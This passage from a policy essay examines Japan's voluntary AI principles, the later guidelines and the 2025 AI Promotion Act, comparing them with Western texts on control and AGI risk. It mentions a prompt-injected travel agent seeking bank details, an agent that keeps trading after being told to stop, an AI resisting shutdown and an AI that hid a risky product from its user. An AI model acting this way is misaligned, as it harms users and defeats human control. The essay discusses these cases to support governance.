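- Accountability now applies to all users, whereas the draft had limited it to service providers and business users. It means making clear who is responsible, explaining the decision and, if necessary, paying compensation.
- Profiling, which means using data to infer what someone is like, moved from privacy to dignity and autonomy. The commentary lists harms that can occur without any leak of data, such as judging a person by the traits of a group.
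- Government offices received advice of their own. They should be able to explain AI decisions, and could include social minorities in the design of a system and limit by contract what a supplier may keep secret.

The last change is especially valuable because people can't take their business elsewhere if a tax office treats them unfairly.

### The trade-offs

The Conference admitted that a company can't follow every principle fully at once. A chart in the commentary shows these conflicts:

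| More of this | May mean |
|---|---|
| Explainability | Less accuracy, higher costs, more worries about privacy and security |
| Records of what the system did | Higher costs, more worries about privacy and security |
| Privacy | Less accuracy, because distinctive data is missing |
| Representative data | More worries about privacy and security, because it takes more data |
| Removal of bias | Less accuracy, because the data no longer has its original pattern |

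The conflict between explainability and privacy is the least obvious. One way to explain a judgement is to show which training examples influenced it most. A hospital program that does this may show a patient why it flagged a possible disease, but may also reveal details of another patient's case.

The commentary's definitions of fairness can also conflict with each other. One requires a program to give the same results for different groups, and another requires its errors to be equally common in each group. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for a driving job, and that 50 of the men and 30 of the women have the required licence. A program that selects exactly those 80 people makes no errors, so it meets the second definition, but it fails the first because it selects 50% of the men and 30% of the women.

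The commentary explains the second definition badly. A footnote about hiring describes matching the pattern of men and women hired in the real data, which could preserve any past discrimination.

Whether removing bias reduces accuracy also depends on what a company measures. If managers used to reject qualified women, a fairer hiring program will be worse at predicting those managers' decisions but may be better at finding good workers. The Conference advised companies to keep the trade-offs in mind but didn't say which principle should come first.

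### Could consumers do their part?

The Conference asked less of consumers than of companies, calling the measures for companies "expected" and those for consumers only "desirable". It advised consumers to learn about an AI product's risks and how to use it, check regularly that they are using it properly, install updates and report signs of trouble. It also advised them not to let excessive fondness for a robot pet lead them to tell it secrets. Consumers who have the final decision should know enough to make it.

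Some of these duties are easy for users, such as installing updates, at least if the product asks first. Others, such as questioning an AI system's judgement, depend on knowing that AI is involved. The *AI Working Group Report* (2020), from the Consumer Affairs Agency's Study Group on Consumers' Response to Digitalization, includes a survey of 36,972 consumers, 32 percent of whom had used AI for voice recognition or conversation. Only 4 percent said they had used a service in which AI carried out an examination, such as a check on a loan application, while 12.6 percent did not know whether a service they had used did this.

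Many respondents asked for simpler explanations, and some complained about difficult words in katakana, the script Japanese uses for foreign terms. The Study Group's report noted that few official documents on AI connected their warnings to specific actions that consumers could take. The agency therefore published a handbook that explains what AI can and cannot do, with points to check for each kind of product and advice on whom to contact if problems arise.

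A handbook can explain how to change a smart speaker's settings, but not how a bank's program came to reject a particular borrower. The report noted that without the reasons, applicants would not know how to improve their chances. It also warned that people tend to trust automated judgements too much, which makes it harder for them to be the final check on an AI system.

The report called better-informed consumers and responsible businesses "two sides of the same coin". It said that businesses should make clear what data they collect and how they use it, and that it would be desirable to let people erase data they had entered. Consumers also had trouble working out whom to tell when something went wrong, because a single product may involve a developer, a manufacturer and a service provider. The working group wanted this problem solved but did not say which of the three should solve it.

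## What companies and later law did with the voluntary principles

The principles of 2017 to 2019 were not legally binding, so they could work only by changing what people chose to do. That effect is hard to observe from outside. For example, a staffing agency might want to use AI to sort job applications. Its managers' awareness of the principles would be weak evidence that the principles matter there. A published company code would be somewhat better evidence, and a committee that reviews new software would be better still. But applicants benefit only if the committee rejects or changes a program that the agency would otherwise have used. Even then, the agency may have acted because of a privacy law, a client's concerns or a scandal at a competitor.

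A good study of the effects of adopting voluntary principles would follow many firms for several years and compare those that adopted them with similar firms that did not. Kyoko Yoshinaga, a legal scholar, and James Wright reach opposite conclusions about Japan's approach, and neither cites such a study.

### The company codes

Several large companies wrote codes at about the same time as the government. Sony issued its AI Ethics Guidelines in September 2018. Fujitsu followed with its Group AI Commitment in March 2019, NEC with its AI and Human Rights Principles in April and NTT Data with its own guidelines in May. Much of the vocabulary in these codes is the government's. Fujitsu promised "human centric" AI that supports people's decisions, along with transparency and accountability. NEC listed fairness, privacy, transparency and "proper utilization", which is also the first of MIC's principles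 for users. Neither company had a heading for controllability or fair competition.

Ideas could easily have travelled from the companies to the government, so the resemblance doesn't show that the government changed the companies' minds. Sony's code came out six months before the Social Principles, and Fujitsu's came out the month ministers adopted them. The companies had also helped write the official texts. Leaders of Fujitsu, NEC and NTT Data sat on MIC's Conference, and Sony's Hiroaki Kitano was vice-chair of the council behind the Social Principles.

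There is better evidence that some firms set up procedures. MIC and METI's *Outline of "AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2"* (2026) lists ten companies and the city of Kobe as examples of AI governance. The two ministries' March 2026 slides include updated entries on how NEC, Toshiba, Fujitsu, SoftBank and NTT Data analyse risks, and how they strengthened their organisations and revised their rules as AI spread. These firms did more than publish a code, but the ministries picked them as models, so the list doesn't show how common good practice is.

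IBM joined the list in 2026, nine years after its representative complained that even voluntary guidelines would limit its research. Its entry describes a Responsible Technology Board and the work of its AI ethics team in Japan. IBM is an American company that answers to customers and regulators in many countries, so Japan's guidelines can be only a small part of the reason for these measures.

### What the surveys measured

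MIC reported in February 2025 that 79 percent of businesses in its survey knew of the AI Guidelines for Business, which had replaced the earlier guidelines in 2024. Seventy percent knew of AI guidelines for particular industries. The ministry took the result as a sign that its publicity had worked.

The figures probably come from an October 2024 online survey, whose design appears in MIC's *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024). MIC sent it through three industry associations it already had ties with, including the Japan Deep Learning Association, and hoped for about 50 replies. One would expect nearly every member of such an association to have heard of the government's AI guidelines. If a fifth had not, awareness among regional banks or small factories was probably much lower.

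Awareness of the guidelines is also the weakest kind of evidence that firms use them. MIC acknowledged this when it wrote that it wanted firms to use the guidelines properly, not merely know of them. For its next survey, in October and November 2025, MIC approached members of five bodies and also asked about risk analysis and governance. One was the AI Governance Association, whose members are among the firms most likely to have addressed these subjects already.

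### From METI's guidelines to the AI Promotion Act

According to Wright, METI argued in 2019 that the state should set goals for companies instead of detailed rules, and in 2021 it recommended what it called agile governance. Another METI report that year concluded that Japan should rely mainly on soft law for the time being. According to Yoshinaga, the ministry published its Governance Guidelines for Implementation of AI Principles in 2022, with tools and case studies for managing risk.

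Agile governance is a cycle in which a company studies the benefits and risks of an AI system, decides whether to go ahead, sets goals, designs a management system to meet them, runs it and checks the results. The company then repeats the cycle, because the technology and public expectations will have changed. The staffing agency, for example, might decide that its program must not reject qualified women more often than qualified men, compare the rates each month, and investigate when a new client's data causes a difference. The decision whether to go ahead was missing from the Utilization Guidelines, whose chart of phases began only once a company was building the system. The weakness of agile governance is that the company sets the goals and also judges whether it has met them.

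In April 2024 MIC and METI merged METI's text, the R&D Guidelines and the Utilization Guidelines into the AI Guidelines for Business. They have revised them several times, most recently on 31 March 2026 as *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026). The ministries said they kept the guidelines non-binding because Japan needs AI to make up for its shrinking workforce, lawmaking is slower than the technology, and detailed rules might hold back innovation. The last two are good reasons to keep technical detail out of a statute but much weaker reasons for having no penalties, since parliament could pass a short general duty and leave the details to guidelines.

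Parliament passed a general law, the AI Promotion Act, in 2025. The act took full effect on 1 September and sets out responsibilities for national and local government, research bodies, businesses and citizens, but it has no direct penalties. According to Yoshinaga, it lets ministries ask businesses for information, study cases in which misuse of AI harmed people's rights or interests, and respond with guidance or advice. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba said the government wanted Japan to be the easiest country in which to study, build and use AI.

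Article 13 of the Act calls for a government guideline, and the prime minister's new Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters adopted the *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* on 19 December 2025. It is based on the Social Principles, so a voluntary text from 2019 now guides the application of a statute. The new guideline is also voluntary. It gives no single definition or standard of "appropriateness" and leaves each organisation to work out its own measures.

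### What the later drafters kept, moved and dropped

The AI Guidelines for Business and the December guideline have the same ten headings. Nine of them are the seven Social Principles, with fairness, accountability and transparency split into three. The tenth is safety, which was a principle in both of MIC's texts. So the headings changed very little in six years, though some of the clauses under them did change.

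| Subject | Texts of 2017–2019 | Version 1.2, March 2026 | Guideline of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | R&D Guidelines: a separate principle; developers "pay attention to" controllability | A point under safety; companies "ensure" controllability as necessary | No separate item; a person makes the final decision on the scope and conditions of AI use |
| Collaboration between systems | A separate principle in both MIC texts | Points under innovation, security and accountability | Not one of the ten elements |
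| Manipulation | Social Principles: safeguards are "desirable" | Companies should not make or use AI whose purpose is to manipulate people | A footnote on information manipulation, under fairness |
| Reasons for a decision | Social Principles: not among the examples of suitable explanations | Companies should answer people who ask about an evaluation | Explainability "within reasonable limits" |
| Fair competition | Social Principles: countries and companies must not abuse dominance | Companies are "expected" to maintain fair competition | No unfair practices, even where a few hold most AI resources |
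| Consumers | Utilization Guidelines: learn about products, install updates, check use | Outside the scope | Citizens should learn about AI and take responsibility for decisions |

Controllability is no longer a separate principle, but the guidelines again use the verb "ensure" for it, which the 2017 drafters had removed. Companies should now ensure that people can control AI "as necessary", with regular monitoring, in a way that fits the system's purpose and the harm it could do. The ministries did not change this clause in the 2026 edition, according to the marked-up version of MIC and METI's *AI Guidelines for Business* (2026). Yoshinaga would like controllability to be a separate principle again.

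Under a nearby clause, companies are to develop, provide and use AI only within the range they can control. Read literally, this clause is stricter than the R&D Guidelines, which let a developer release a system it could not reliably stop as long as the developer admitted this. But the same sentence also mentions damage from unintended uses, so the drafters may have been thinking only of misuse.

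The clearest improvement is for people whom a company judges with the help of AI. Under this clause, the company should tell them it is using AI, have a person make a reasonable judgement, and respond if they demand an explanation. A rejected job applicant could quote the clause to the staffing agency but could not enforce it in court, because it creates no right.

The December document keeps an old ambiguity. It calls for a person to make the final decision about "the scope and conditions for utilizing AI", which closely resembles the 2019 wording about people deciding how to use AI. The agency's directors could comply by voting to let the program reject applicants on its own. A more useful addition is that operators of AI-based systems should prepare a plan for carrying on when the system breaks down. A hospital with a tested backup plan can stop a faulty program and keep treating patients.

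### AI agents in version 1.2

MIC and METI define an AI agent as a system that "perceives its environment and acts autonomously to achieve a specific goal". The definition includes systems with only modest autonomy. They also define physical AI as systems that turn their judgements into movement, such as mobile robots.

The main text contains little more than the definitions, and the practical advice is in the appendix. The ministries' slides list the new risks: agents may do things that nobody intended, offer attackers more ways in, send internal data to outsiders and become harder to control as they grow more complex. The advice differs by role:

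- **Developers** should limit the data an agent handles to what it needs. They should also know that when a language model gives grounds for a decision, it is producing a plausible reason, not an account of how it reached the decision.
- **Providers** should build in a way for people to exercise judgement, restrict the tools and outside systems an agent can reach, and give it only the permissions it needs.
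- **Business users** should regularly check and report on what the agent has done. Where its output could do serious harm, they should rely on the built-in human judgement.

The ministries' examples include an agent that suggests and books travel. An employer following the advice might let the agent read staff calendars and reserve trains, but not open the payroll system or, without a manager's approval, pay for anything above a set price. If a malicious web page tricked the agent into looking for bank details, the agent would have no access to them. Limits on permissions are the best part of the advice because they work even when nobody is monitoring the agent.

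Human approval is less dependable. A manager who has approved 200 sensible bookings will probably approve the next one without reading it. The main text warns about this automation bias and recommends training people and having them think through the reasons before they approve. This is harder when the manager's easiest source of plausible reasons is the agent itself. Checking the log helps prevent the next mistake, but it comes too late to stop a payment that has already gone out.

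The ministries gave the least guidance on agents that work together. They covered "agentic AI", their term for systems that use several agents, with a footnote and a warning that it may amplify risks, and left the details for later years. MIC had focused particularly on connected AI systems in 2016. Ten years later, when companies were connecting them, its guidance on these systems was less detailed than its guidance on single agents.

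### Yoshinaga's case for soft law

Yoshinaga argues that soft law works in Japan because companies have strong reasons to follow guidelines that nobody can enforce. A firm that ignores them could damage its reputation, lose government support or provoke stricter rules later. Leading firms also sit on the government's expert panels, which implicitly commits them to the guidelines those panels produce. Yoshinaga adds, without giving figures, that many technology companies were following the three earlier guidelines before the ministries merged them.

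The part about seats on panels fits the record well. MIC still has the Conference approve changes to the guidelines. Osamu Sudoh is its chair, Susumu Hirano is vice-chair, and one member is from Sony. Many of the companies in the appendix also had seats when the Conference wrote its first guidelines. But this reason applies only to firms that have a seat or some hope of getting one. As the guidelines grew longer, the ministries found they had to consider small businesses and local governments that were new to AI governance, and they planned a beginner's handbook and a chatbot to help people find the relevant passages.

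Fear for reputation can influence a company only if outsiders can find out what it did. In 2017 MIC dropped its idea of voluntary assessment by an impartial body, which would have helped them find out. The G7's Hiroshima process, which Japan launched in 2023, has since provided a small part of this information by letting developers of advanced AI report publicly on how they follow its code of conduct. By March 2026, 25 organisations had reported, including nine Japanese companies. Participants told MIC that reporting had improved coordination between teams and clarified how they divided resources among risks. The benefits that MIC and METI list do not include any case of a company changing or withdrawing a product.

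The threat of stricter rules depends on the government's willingness to impose them. That willingness is harder to believe in, at least for now, because the law has no penalties and the government has promised to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

Government purchasing gives the voluntary principles more force. In May 2025 the Digital Agency issued a guideline on how ministries should buy and use generative AI, which applies the principles of the AI Guidelines for Business to procurement and contracts. Suppliers that want ministry business now have a commercial reason to follow these principles, and ministries can make them binding by writing them into contracts.

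Yoshinaga also points out that Japan does not rely on soft law alone. Firms that use high-speed trading algorithms, for instance, must register and manage their risks, which is a real safeguard against the kind of market crash that worried a member of the 2019 council. But some of Yoshinaga's other examples loosen the law. Parliament amended the copyright and personal data laws to make it easier to train AI, and the traffic law to allow highly automated driving under certain conditions. These changes may well be sensible, but they don't make up for a lack of enforcement elsewhere.

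### Wright's charge of ethics-washing

Ethics-washing means using ethical language to look responsible and put off regulation. In *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, Wright calls the country's principles "ethics-washing on a national scale". Wright argues that the documents are vague, have no means of enforcement, and treat ethical problems as future ones without addressing present discrimination. Officials could also claim a success at home by presenting the principles abroad, whether or not companies changed anything.

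Wright's best example is the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, which set up its ethics committee after an outcry over a sexist journal cover. The committee's 2017 guidelines did not mention sexism or gender discrimination, and its chair told members there was no pressing plan to check research against the guidelines. Wright finds the same gap in the government's 100-billion-yen Moonshot research programme. Its first goal is to free people from the limits of body, brain, space and time by 2050, yet all nine programme managers were Japanese men.

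Wright is right about enforcement for every text from 2017 to 2019, and the 2025 Act has changed little in this respect. The complaint about vagueness was always less fair to the Utilization Guidelines, which have a long practical commentary, and it is weaker now that companies can work through METI's cycle, a checklist and a worksheet. Some of this material is too long, however.

The charge that the principles do nothing about inequality needs qualifying. The Social Principles forbid unjust discrimination and name the reduction of social disparities as a purpose of AI. The 2026 appendix lists discriminatory outputs, unemployment, and the concentration of data and profits among the risks. The ministries moved discriminatory outputs from the technical risks to the ethical and legal ones because a program's technical features alone don't show whether it discriminates. The later drafters' remedies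 are mostly education, retraining and checks for bias. They note that some risks need a response from society as a whole, but they don't propose one for workers whose jobs disappear or for profits that go to a few firms. MIC's 2016 panel had at least included redistribution in its list of issues.

"Washing" also suggests an attempt to mislead, but the drafters had said openly that they did not intend their texts to lead to regulation. The word better fits the government's description of a future without gender barriers, because the people it chose to plan that future were almost all men.

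Wright's sources also don't establish the stronger claim that the principles help to preserve inequality. Official documents and three interviews with committee members can show what the drafters wanted and what they left out, but not what a bank did with its lending software.

### What nobody has counted

A period with few scandals could mean that companies were following the guidelines or that they were breaking them unnoticed. Yoshinaga's theory can be checked because it predicts that a company caught ignoring the guidelines would lose contracts, customers or official goodwill, but Yoshinaga names no company to which this has happened. Wright's theory predicts that firms with a code treat applicants, borrowers and workers no better than firms without one, and nobody in this dispute has compared them.

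It is also unknown how often reviewers overrule AI systems, how many projects company committees have stopped, and whether small firms act on the principles at all. Officials could start to find out by using their power to request information under the 2025 Act. They could choose employers at random, instead of through friendly associations, and ask each one which AI system it last changed or rejected because of its principles, and for the records of that decision.

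## Control, autonomy and long-term risk: the Japanese documents beside Western ones

The Japanese principles give companies little guidance on what to do if an AI system stops obeying instructions, and even less on AGI or on how to prevent a national or global AI disaster. Four foreign texts from the same years help to show whether this was unusual.

The Asilomar Principles came out of the Californian conference that Matsuo attended in January 2017. They are 23 short statements by AI researchers and people concerned about long-term risk, who did not need government approval. The other three documents appeared within two months in 2019, according to the Conference's survey of foreign work. The engineers' association IEEE published the first edition of *Ethically Aligned Design* on 25 March, four days before Japanese ministers adopted the Social Principles. The European Commission's expert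 group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April. The OECD's 36 members and six partner countries signed up to its AI principles on 22 May.

| | MIC's guidelines, 2017 and 2019 | Social Principles, 2019 | Asilomar, 2017 | IEEE, 2019 | EU experts, 2019 | OECD, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control or shutdown | 2017: controllability is a principle. 2019: human intervention, and a kill switch "where possible" | People decide how to use AI; nothing on shutdown | People choose whether and how to hand decisions to AI | AI stays subordinate to human judgement and control | Human oversight is a requirement; a checklist asks about a stop button | Safeguards such as a capacity for human determination |
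| Limits on machine autonomy | Developers look out for reward hacking and unintended learning; users divide roles between people and AI | None | Strict controls on AI that improves or copies itself | No rights equal to human rights for the foreseeable future | Less oversight calls for more testing and stricter governance | No specific limit |
| AGI or superintelligence | The definition of AI "may include" AGI | No mention | Superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity | None in this edition; a chapter in earlier drafts | A footnote on long-term concerns | No mention |
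| Catastrophic risk | No separate provision | None for AI itself | Planning in proportion to the expected harm | Not one of the eight principles | Rare, extreme events to keep in mind | No separate provision |

The Asilomar Principles go furthest. One of them says people should plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact, meaning the size of the harm multiplied by its likelihood. By this rule, a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that kills ten million people deserves as much effort as the certain deaths of ten thousand. The Advisory Board's essay had found a threat to humanity quite unlikely, but that finding leaves out the size of the harm.

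The Cabinet Office's Social Principles mention the survival of humankind in the first sentence of the introduction. But the dangers listed there are environmental problems, economic disparity and the depletion of resources, and the document presents AI as a key technology for overcoming them.

On human control, the European text is the most useful because it distinguishes three arrangements. A person can step into every decision, monitor the system while it runs, or keep the power to decide whether, when and how to use it. The text describes stepping into every decision as often neither possible nor desirable. Kitano had made much the same objection in February 2019, when the council on the Social Principles struck out its clause on human intervention. The Europeans accepted the objection and still included a question about a stop button, so the Japanese council could have done the same.

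Texts that many governments had to sign tend to cover AGI less, but the IEEE also cut its coverage without needing any government's approval. Its drafts of 2016 and 2017 had a chapter on the safety of AGI and superintelligence, and members of MIC's subcommittee cited the IEEE in 2017 as a reason to cover AGI. The IEEE left the chapter out of its 2019 edition. The Conference, which had followed the IEEE's example, kept its "may include" wording that year and so went slightly further on AGI than the IEEE did.

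### What happened to controllability

MIC called for "ensuring controllability of the AI network system by humans" in its eight principles of 2016. The Conference kept the heading in 2017 but asked developers only to pay attention to controllability. The Advisory Board treated control as a matter for research. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, the official Takao Nitta told the new council on the Social Principles about this part of the board's report in May 2018. The council then left controllability out of its seven principles.

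In the Utilization Guidelines, the Conference shifted its focus from the machine to the people around it. It made human intervention a point under proper utilization, gave criteria for when a person should decide, and marked the point as relevant to six of the seven phases of use. Its list of future work included how doctors, lawyers and accountants should share tasks with AI, but no research on keeping a system under control.

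Suppose a town is considering having an AI system run the pumps and valves of its waterworks. The Social Principles cover the town council's decision about whether to use AI at all. The Utilization Guidelines mainly cover the engineers' judgement about when to step in, for example if the pressure drops. The R&D Guidelines cover the requirement that the valves respond when the engineers do step in.

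Human intervention can't replace controllability, because engineers' good judgement is no use if the system doesn't respond to their commands. The Conference presumably relied on its two sets of guidelines to work together. But the Social Principles rank above both, and a ministry or company that read only the Social Principles would not learn that someone had to be able to stop the system.

A small part of the Advisory Board's idea survived in the security principle, under which society must promote research on AI ranging "from immediate measures to deep essential understanding", including ways to assess and reduce risks. A ministry could fund work on control under this clause, but the clause does not require it.

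### Two meanings of autonomy

Autonomy can mean a person's ability to make decisions about their own life or a machine's ability to act without instructions at each step. English and Japanese (*jiritsu*) each use one word for both, so readers can easily think a text protects people from independent machines when it only protects their right to choose.

The difference matters when, for example, a family freely lets an AI agent manage its savings. The choice respects the family's autonomy, but the agent then makes hundreds of trades that nobody has reviewed. A gambling app might present the opposite problem. Its owner can switch it off at any moment, so it has little independence, yet it may be very good at wearing down a player's self-control.

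MIC's principles of 2016 and 2017 protected people's autonomy under the heading of ethics, and included a principle of controllability that was meant to limit the autonomy of machines. The Utilization Guidelines had a principle of "human dignity and individual autonomy", which included a warning about AI that manipulates people's decisions and emotions. The Fifth Plan used "autonomy" to refer to machines, and welcomed more of it in connected systems.

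In July 2018, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, officials gave the council drafting the Social Principles a discussion paper that described a future society that respects human dignity and individual autonomy. The final English text uses "autonomy" only once, for machines, in describing the European experts' definition of AI. The council still protected people's self-determination by requiring them to "judge and decide for themselves" how to use AI and by warning against dependence and manipulation, but it set no limit on how independently a machine may act.

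The European and OECD texts also use the word "autonomy" mainly for people. Respect for human autonomy is the first of the EU group's four principles, and the OECD lists autonomy among its human-centred values. The IEEE applies the word to machines, calling its subject "autonomous and intelligent systems". The Asilomar principle on human control covers both meanings, since it says people should choose whether to delegate a decision and the system should then pursue goals people have chosen.

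Both kinds of autonomy are at issue when someone wants to take back control. If the family tells its agent to stop trading and the agent carries on, the agent has become too independent and the family has lost control over its own money. A right to decide how to use AI is therefore incomplete without a way to reverse that decision.

### Yamakawa, Kanai and the Tokyo meetings

Some Japanese researchers well known in the field took AGI seriously. Hiroshi Yamakawa led the AI laboratory of the internet company Dwango and chaired the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit trying to build AGI modelled on the brain. Yamakawa was also chief editor at the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, according to an interview in the Future of Life Institute's *Full Transcript* (2017).

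Yamakawa argued that an AGI modelled on the human brain would be easier for people to understand and get along with than one built differently. The claim about understanding is plausible, since researchers could compare the machine's parts with parts of the brain. Similarity to the brain is a weaker reason to expect good behaviour, because people with ordinary brains deceive one another and seize power.

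The society had a study group on AGI by 2015. In a paper for the group, Seiichiro Sakurai argued that people would inevitably lose a race against such machines and therefore lose their jobs. Sakurai wanted AGI researchers and social scientists to redesign society together to reduce this risk. Inoue had the same worry, and much of the early Japanese discussion of AGI concerned work and income rather than control.

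Ryota Kanai, a neuroscientist and the founder of Araya, helped bring Japan into the foreign debate on AI safety. In October 2017 Araya helped to organise a two-day symposium in Tokyo, which drew 560 people, and then a one-day meeting called Beneficial AI Tokyo. In a presentation for MIC, *AI and SocietyとBeneficial AI Tokyoのご報告*, Kanai said that groups abroad were already settling guidelines for AI at meetings such as Asilomar, and that Japan needed to connect its own work with theirs.

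The symposium had a session on long-term safety, but interest in making machines more independent was at least as strong. According to an account published by the Future of Life Institute, a panel of Kanai, the Tokyo professor Yasuo Kuniyoshi and Marek Rosa of the Czech company GoodAI discussed which research problems were most urgent. One of their answers was intrinsic motivation, which gives a machine an internal drive to explore instead of a reward for each task. Such a machine might learn much more, but it would be harder for its designers to predict.

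*AI & Society Symposium*, a report by Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes Beneficial AI Tokyo as following the example of earlier safety conferences in Puerto Rico and Asilomar. About 90 people spent the day discussing AI's safety and effects on society, and agreed not to reveal who had said what. They endorsed a "Tokyo Statement", which calls for cooperation instead of competition and for AI that is "demonstrably safe, reliable and robust". The word "demonstrably" sets a stricter standard than anything about safety in the Social Principles, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the statement does not mention AGI, shutdown or catastrophe, even though many of the people behind it studied them.

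### The workshop on avoiding an AI race

On 13 October, 14 people met in Araya's office to discuss how to avoid the dangers of a race to build very powerful AI. They included Kanai, Yamakawa, Arisa Ema and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helps fund work on extreme risks. GoodAI organised the workshop with the AI Roadmap Institute, and Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership wrote the report.

The participants worried that developers might neglect safety in order to finish first, and that a small group might keep the benefits for itself. How bad this would be depends on what form AGI takes. If one developer's system could improve itself and get years ahead, that developer might take everything, and its rivals would have a strong reason to rush. If AGI were a collection of specialised parts, which the report compares to a Swiss Army knife, different developers could control different parts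 and power would be more balanced.

The report therefore suggests making it "okay to come second". If each developer imagined that somebody else would win, they would all want the winner to share the benefits, and so could agree on rules. The organisers listed the difficulty of making the winner keep the agreement among the open questions for a public competition that GoodAI was planning.

The organisers assumed that companies in 2017 were racing only to build better specialised systems, and that a widely recognised race towards self-improving AGI might begin in about 15 years. They also assumed that AGI would require a large, expensive project, though they noted that a small group with a few key insights might be enough. Investment since then has been enormous, so the assumption of an expensive project seems to have been the better guess.

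Rosa and colleagues wrote in the report that people were a greater risk than AI for the time being, and that frightening media stories could lead to overregulation. They did not call for strict rules, and their report put little pressure on governments to regulate AGI.

### What their seats on the council changed

Five of the 2019 council's 25 members had taken part in the October meetings. Ema, Kanai and Yamakawa had been at the workshop, and Kuniyoshi and Matsuo were panellists at Beneficial AI Tokyo, according to the programme on the University of Tokyo's *Beneficial AI Tokyo* page. In July 2018 the council also had a table comparing the Asilomar Principles with texts from MIC, Google, Microsoft and others.

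The final text's fair competition principle includes a clause on wealth and influence that parallels the workshop's worry about a small group keeping the benefits. Kanai had raised a similar fear, but other members were also concerned about dominant companies, so the clause might have been included even without Kanai's input.

The worry about neglecting safety in a race had no such success, and the council was under pressure to hurry. The last theme on the list officials presented at the July meeting was how to speed up the move to an AI-Ready Society. Osamu Sudoh, the chair, said that the head of the council's parent body wanted this discussed. The president of the University of Tokyo had telephoned Sudoh with the same request just before the meeting. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, an adviser to the prime minister had made a similar point.

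Kanai's and Yamakawa's seats had no visible effect on how the Social Principles treat AGI, and they did not give the two researchers a lasting place at the centre of policy. Matsuo chaired the Cabinet Office's new expert panel on AI strategy when it first met in September 2025, and Ema, Kitano and Harayama attended. The Cabinet Office's attendance list includes neither Kanai nor Yamakawa.

### Why the texts have so little on long-term risk

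The drafters certainly knew about long-term AI risk, so they chose to leave it out or give it two pages. An appendix to the Advisory Board's report from Japan's Cabinet Office lists OpenAI, the Future of Life Institute, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that had studied the effects of superhuman AI since 2000.

One reason was a deliberate focus on the near future. Harayama's remark about avoiding science fiction is the best-known example, but Yusuke Doi, an engineer from Preferred Networks, gave a more careful version at the council's first meeting. He said that talk of general AI brings to mind cartoon robots such as Doraemon, and that any real threat would probably take a different form. This is a good reason not to plan for one imagined robot, but it doesn't justify ignoring the whole subject, because people can prepare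 for a system that won't stop without knowing what it looks like. The argument also can't explain why the council rejected a clause on human intervention, which concerned machines that already existed.

The need for consensus matters more for MIC's texts, because the drafters were split over control in 2017. A council that hoped to satisfy Washington and Beijing also had reason to avoid difficult subjects. But the European Commission's group had 52 members and still agreed on a human oversight requirement and a footnote about AGI, so disagreement does not have to keep a subject out of a document, though it usually weakens the wording.

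Industrial aims best explain the Social Principles. Kitano and Matsuo told the first meeting that ethical principles would be pointless unless Japan could win in industry. The July discussion paper then treated most risks as sources of public anxiety, such as job losses, decisions nobody could explain and who held people's data. Officials asked how to remove each worry because it would otherwise slow the adoption of AI. This approach left no obvious place for dangers the public was not yet anxious about, such as an AI system that resisted being switched off.

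The same paper recommended AI as a friendly tool rather than something with a will of its own. Kazuto Ataka of Yahoo Japan had likewise told the council to concentrate on preventing misuse rather than preventing AI from running out of control. If AI is only a tool, the only danger comes from the person using it. This view doesn't account for the Advisory Board's case of an AI system that hid a risky financial product from its own user.

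Wanting an industry to succeed can also be a reason to deal with its risks early. The legal philosopher Takehiro Ohya warned the council that a sudden public scare could bring in very strict rules that took great effort to loosen, as had happened with drones. According to the Cabinet Office's minutes, he thought modest regulation in advance could protect an industry from this. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, which the researcher Danit Gal described at the Tokyo symposium, included building strong safety and control mechanisms. Japanese officials could have presented controllability as part of a competitive industry, as they did with safety in cars.

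### Did Western governments do any better?

Cath, Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the 'Good Society'*, compared reports that the White House, the European Parliament and Britain's House of Commons issued in October 2016. They concluded that the reports dealt well with many ethical and economic questions but lacked a long-term strategy for the society that AI should help to create.

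The White House report discussed superintelligence but concluded that it should have little influence on current policy, because the sensible near-term steps were almost the same whether or not the fears were justified. An American research plan from the same month nevertheless called for work on systems that might improve themselves, including ways to confine them during testing and to check that they still followed their designers' goals. The plan is on the Advisory Board's list of foreign documents, so the board had a government example of how to turn its interest in control into a research programme.

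A draft European Parliament resolution of May 2016 warned that AI might challenge humanity's ability to control what it had created, and perhaps even to ensure its own survival. The resolution adopted in February 2017 kept only the possibility that AI could surpass human intellect in the long term, though an annex told designers to include kill switches.

A House of Lords committee proposed in April 2018, as part of a code, that AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. No Japanese text of the period sets a similar limit on what a machine may do by itself. Officials mentioned the committee's code to the Japanese council three weeks later, at the same meeting where Ataka proposed a ban on AI weapons.

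Japan's government texts contained little about AGI, which was fairly typical. Its record on control is more unusual. Japan raised controllability at the G7 in 2016, ahead of nearly everyone, but the government had left it out of its own main statement by the time the EU's experts made human oversight the first of their seven requirements.

### Yoshinaga's proposal to revive controllability

In November 2025 Yoshinaga suggested that "it may be worth reviving the principle of controllability", because AI systems are becoming more autonomous. The suggestion comes at the end of an article defending Japan's soft law, so it adds to the voluntary approach. But Yoshinaga accepts that the government may need stronger rules if companies don't behave responsibly under the present ones. In a book chapter from the same year, Yoshinaga calls controllability a core principle for the governance and safety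 of AGI.

The case for giving control its own heading again is stronger now than it was in 2017, because AI agents can do damage before anybody notices a fault. In 2024 the OECD added to its principles that people should be able to override, repair or safely retire an AI system that threatens to cause undue harm. Japan supports those principles, so it would not be alone if it made this change. Sanae Takaichi, who presented the original eight principles to the G7, had also become prime minister by the time Yoshinaga wrote.

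The AI Guidelines for Business already tell companies to ensure control "as necessary", but under the heading of safety. A separate principle would at least make companies report on control separately, instead of counting it as covered once they have dealt with ordinary accidents.

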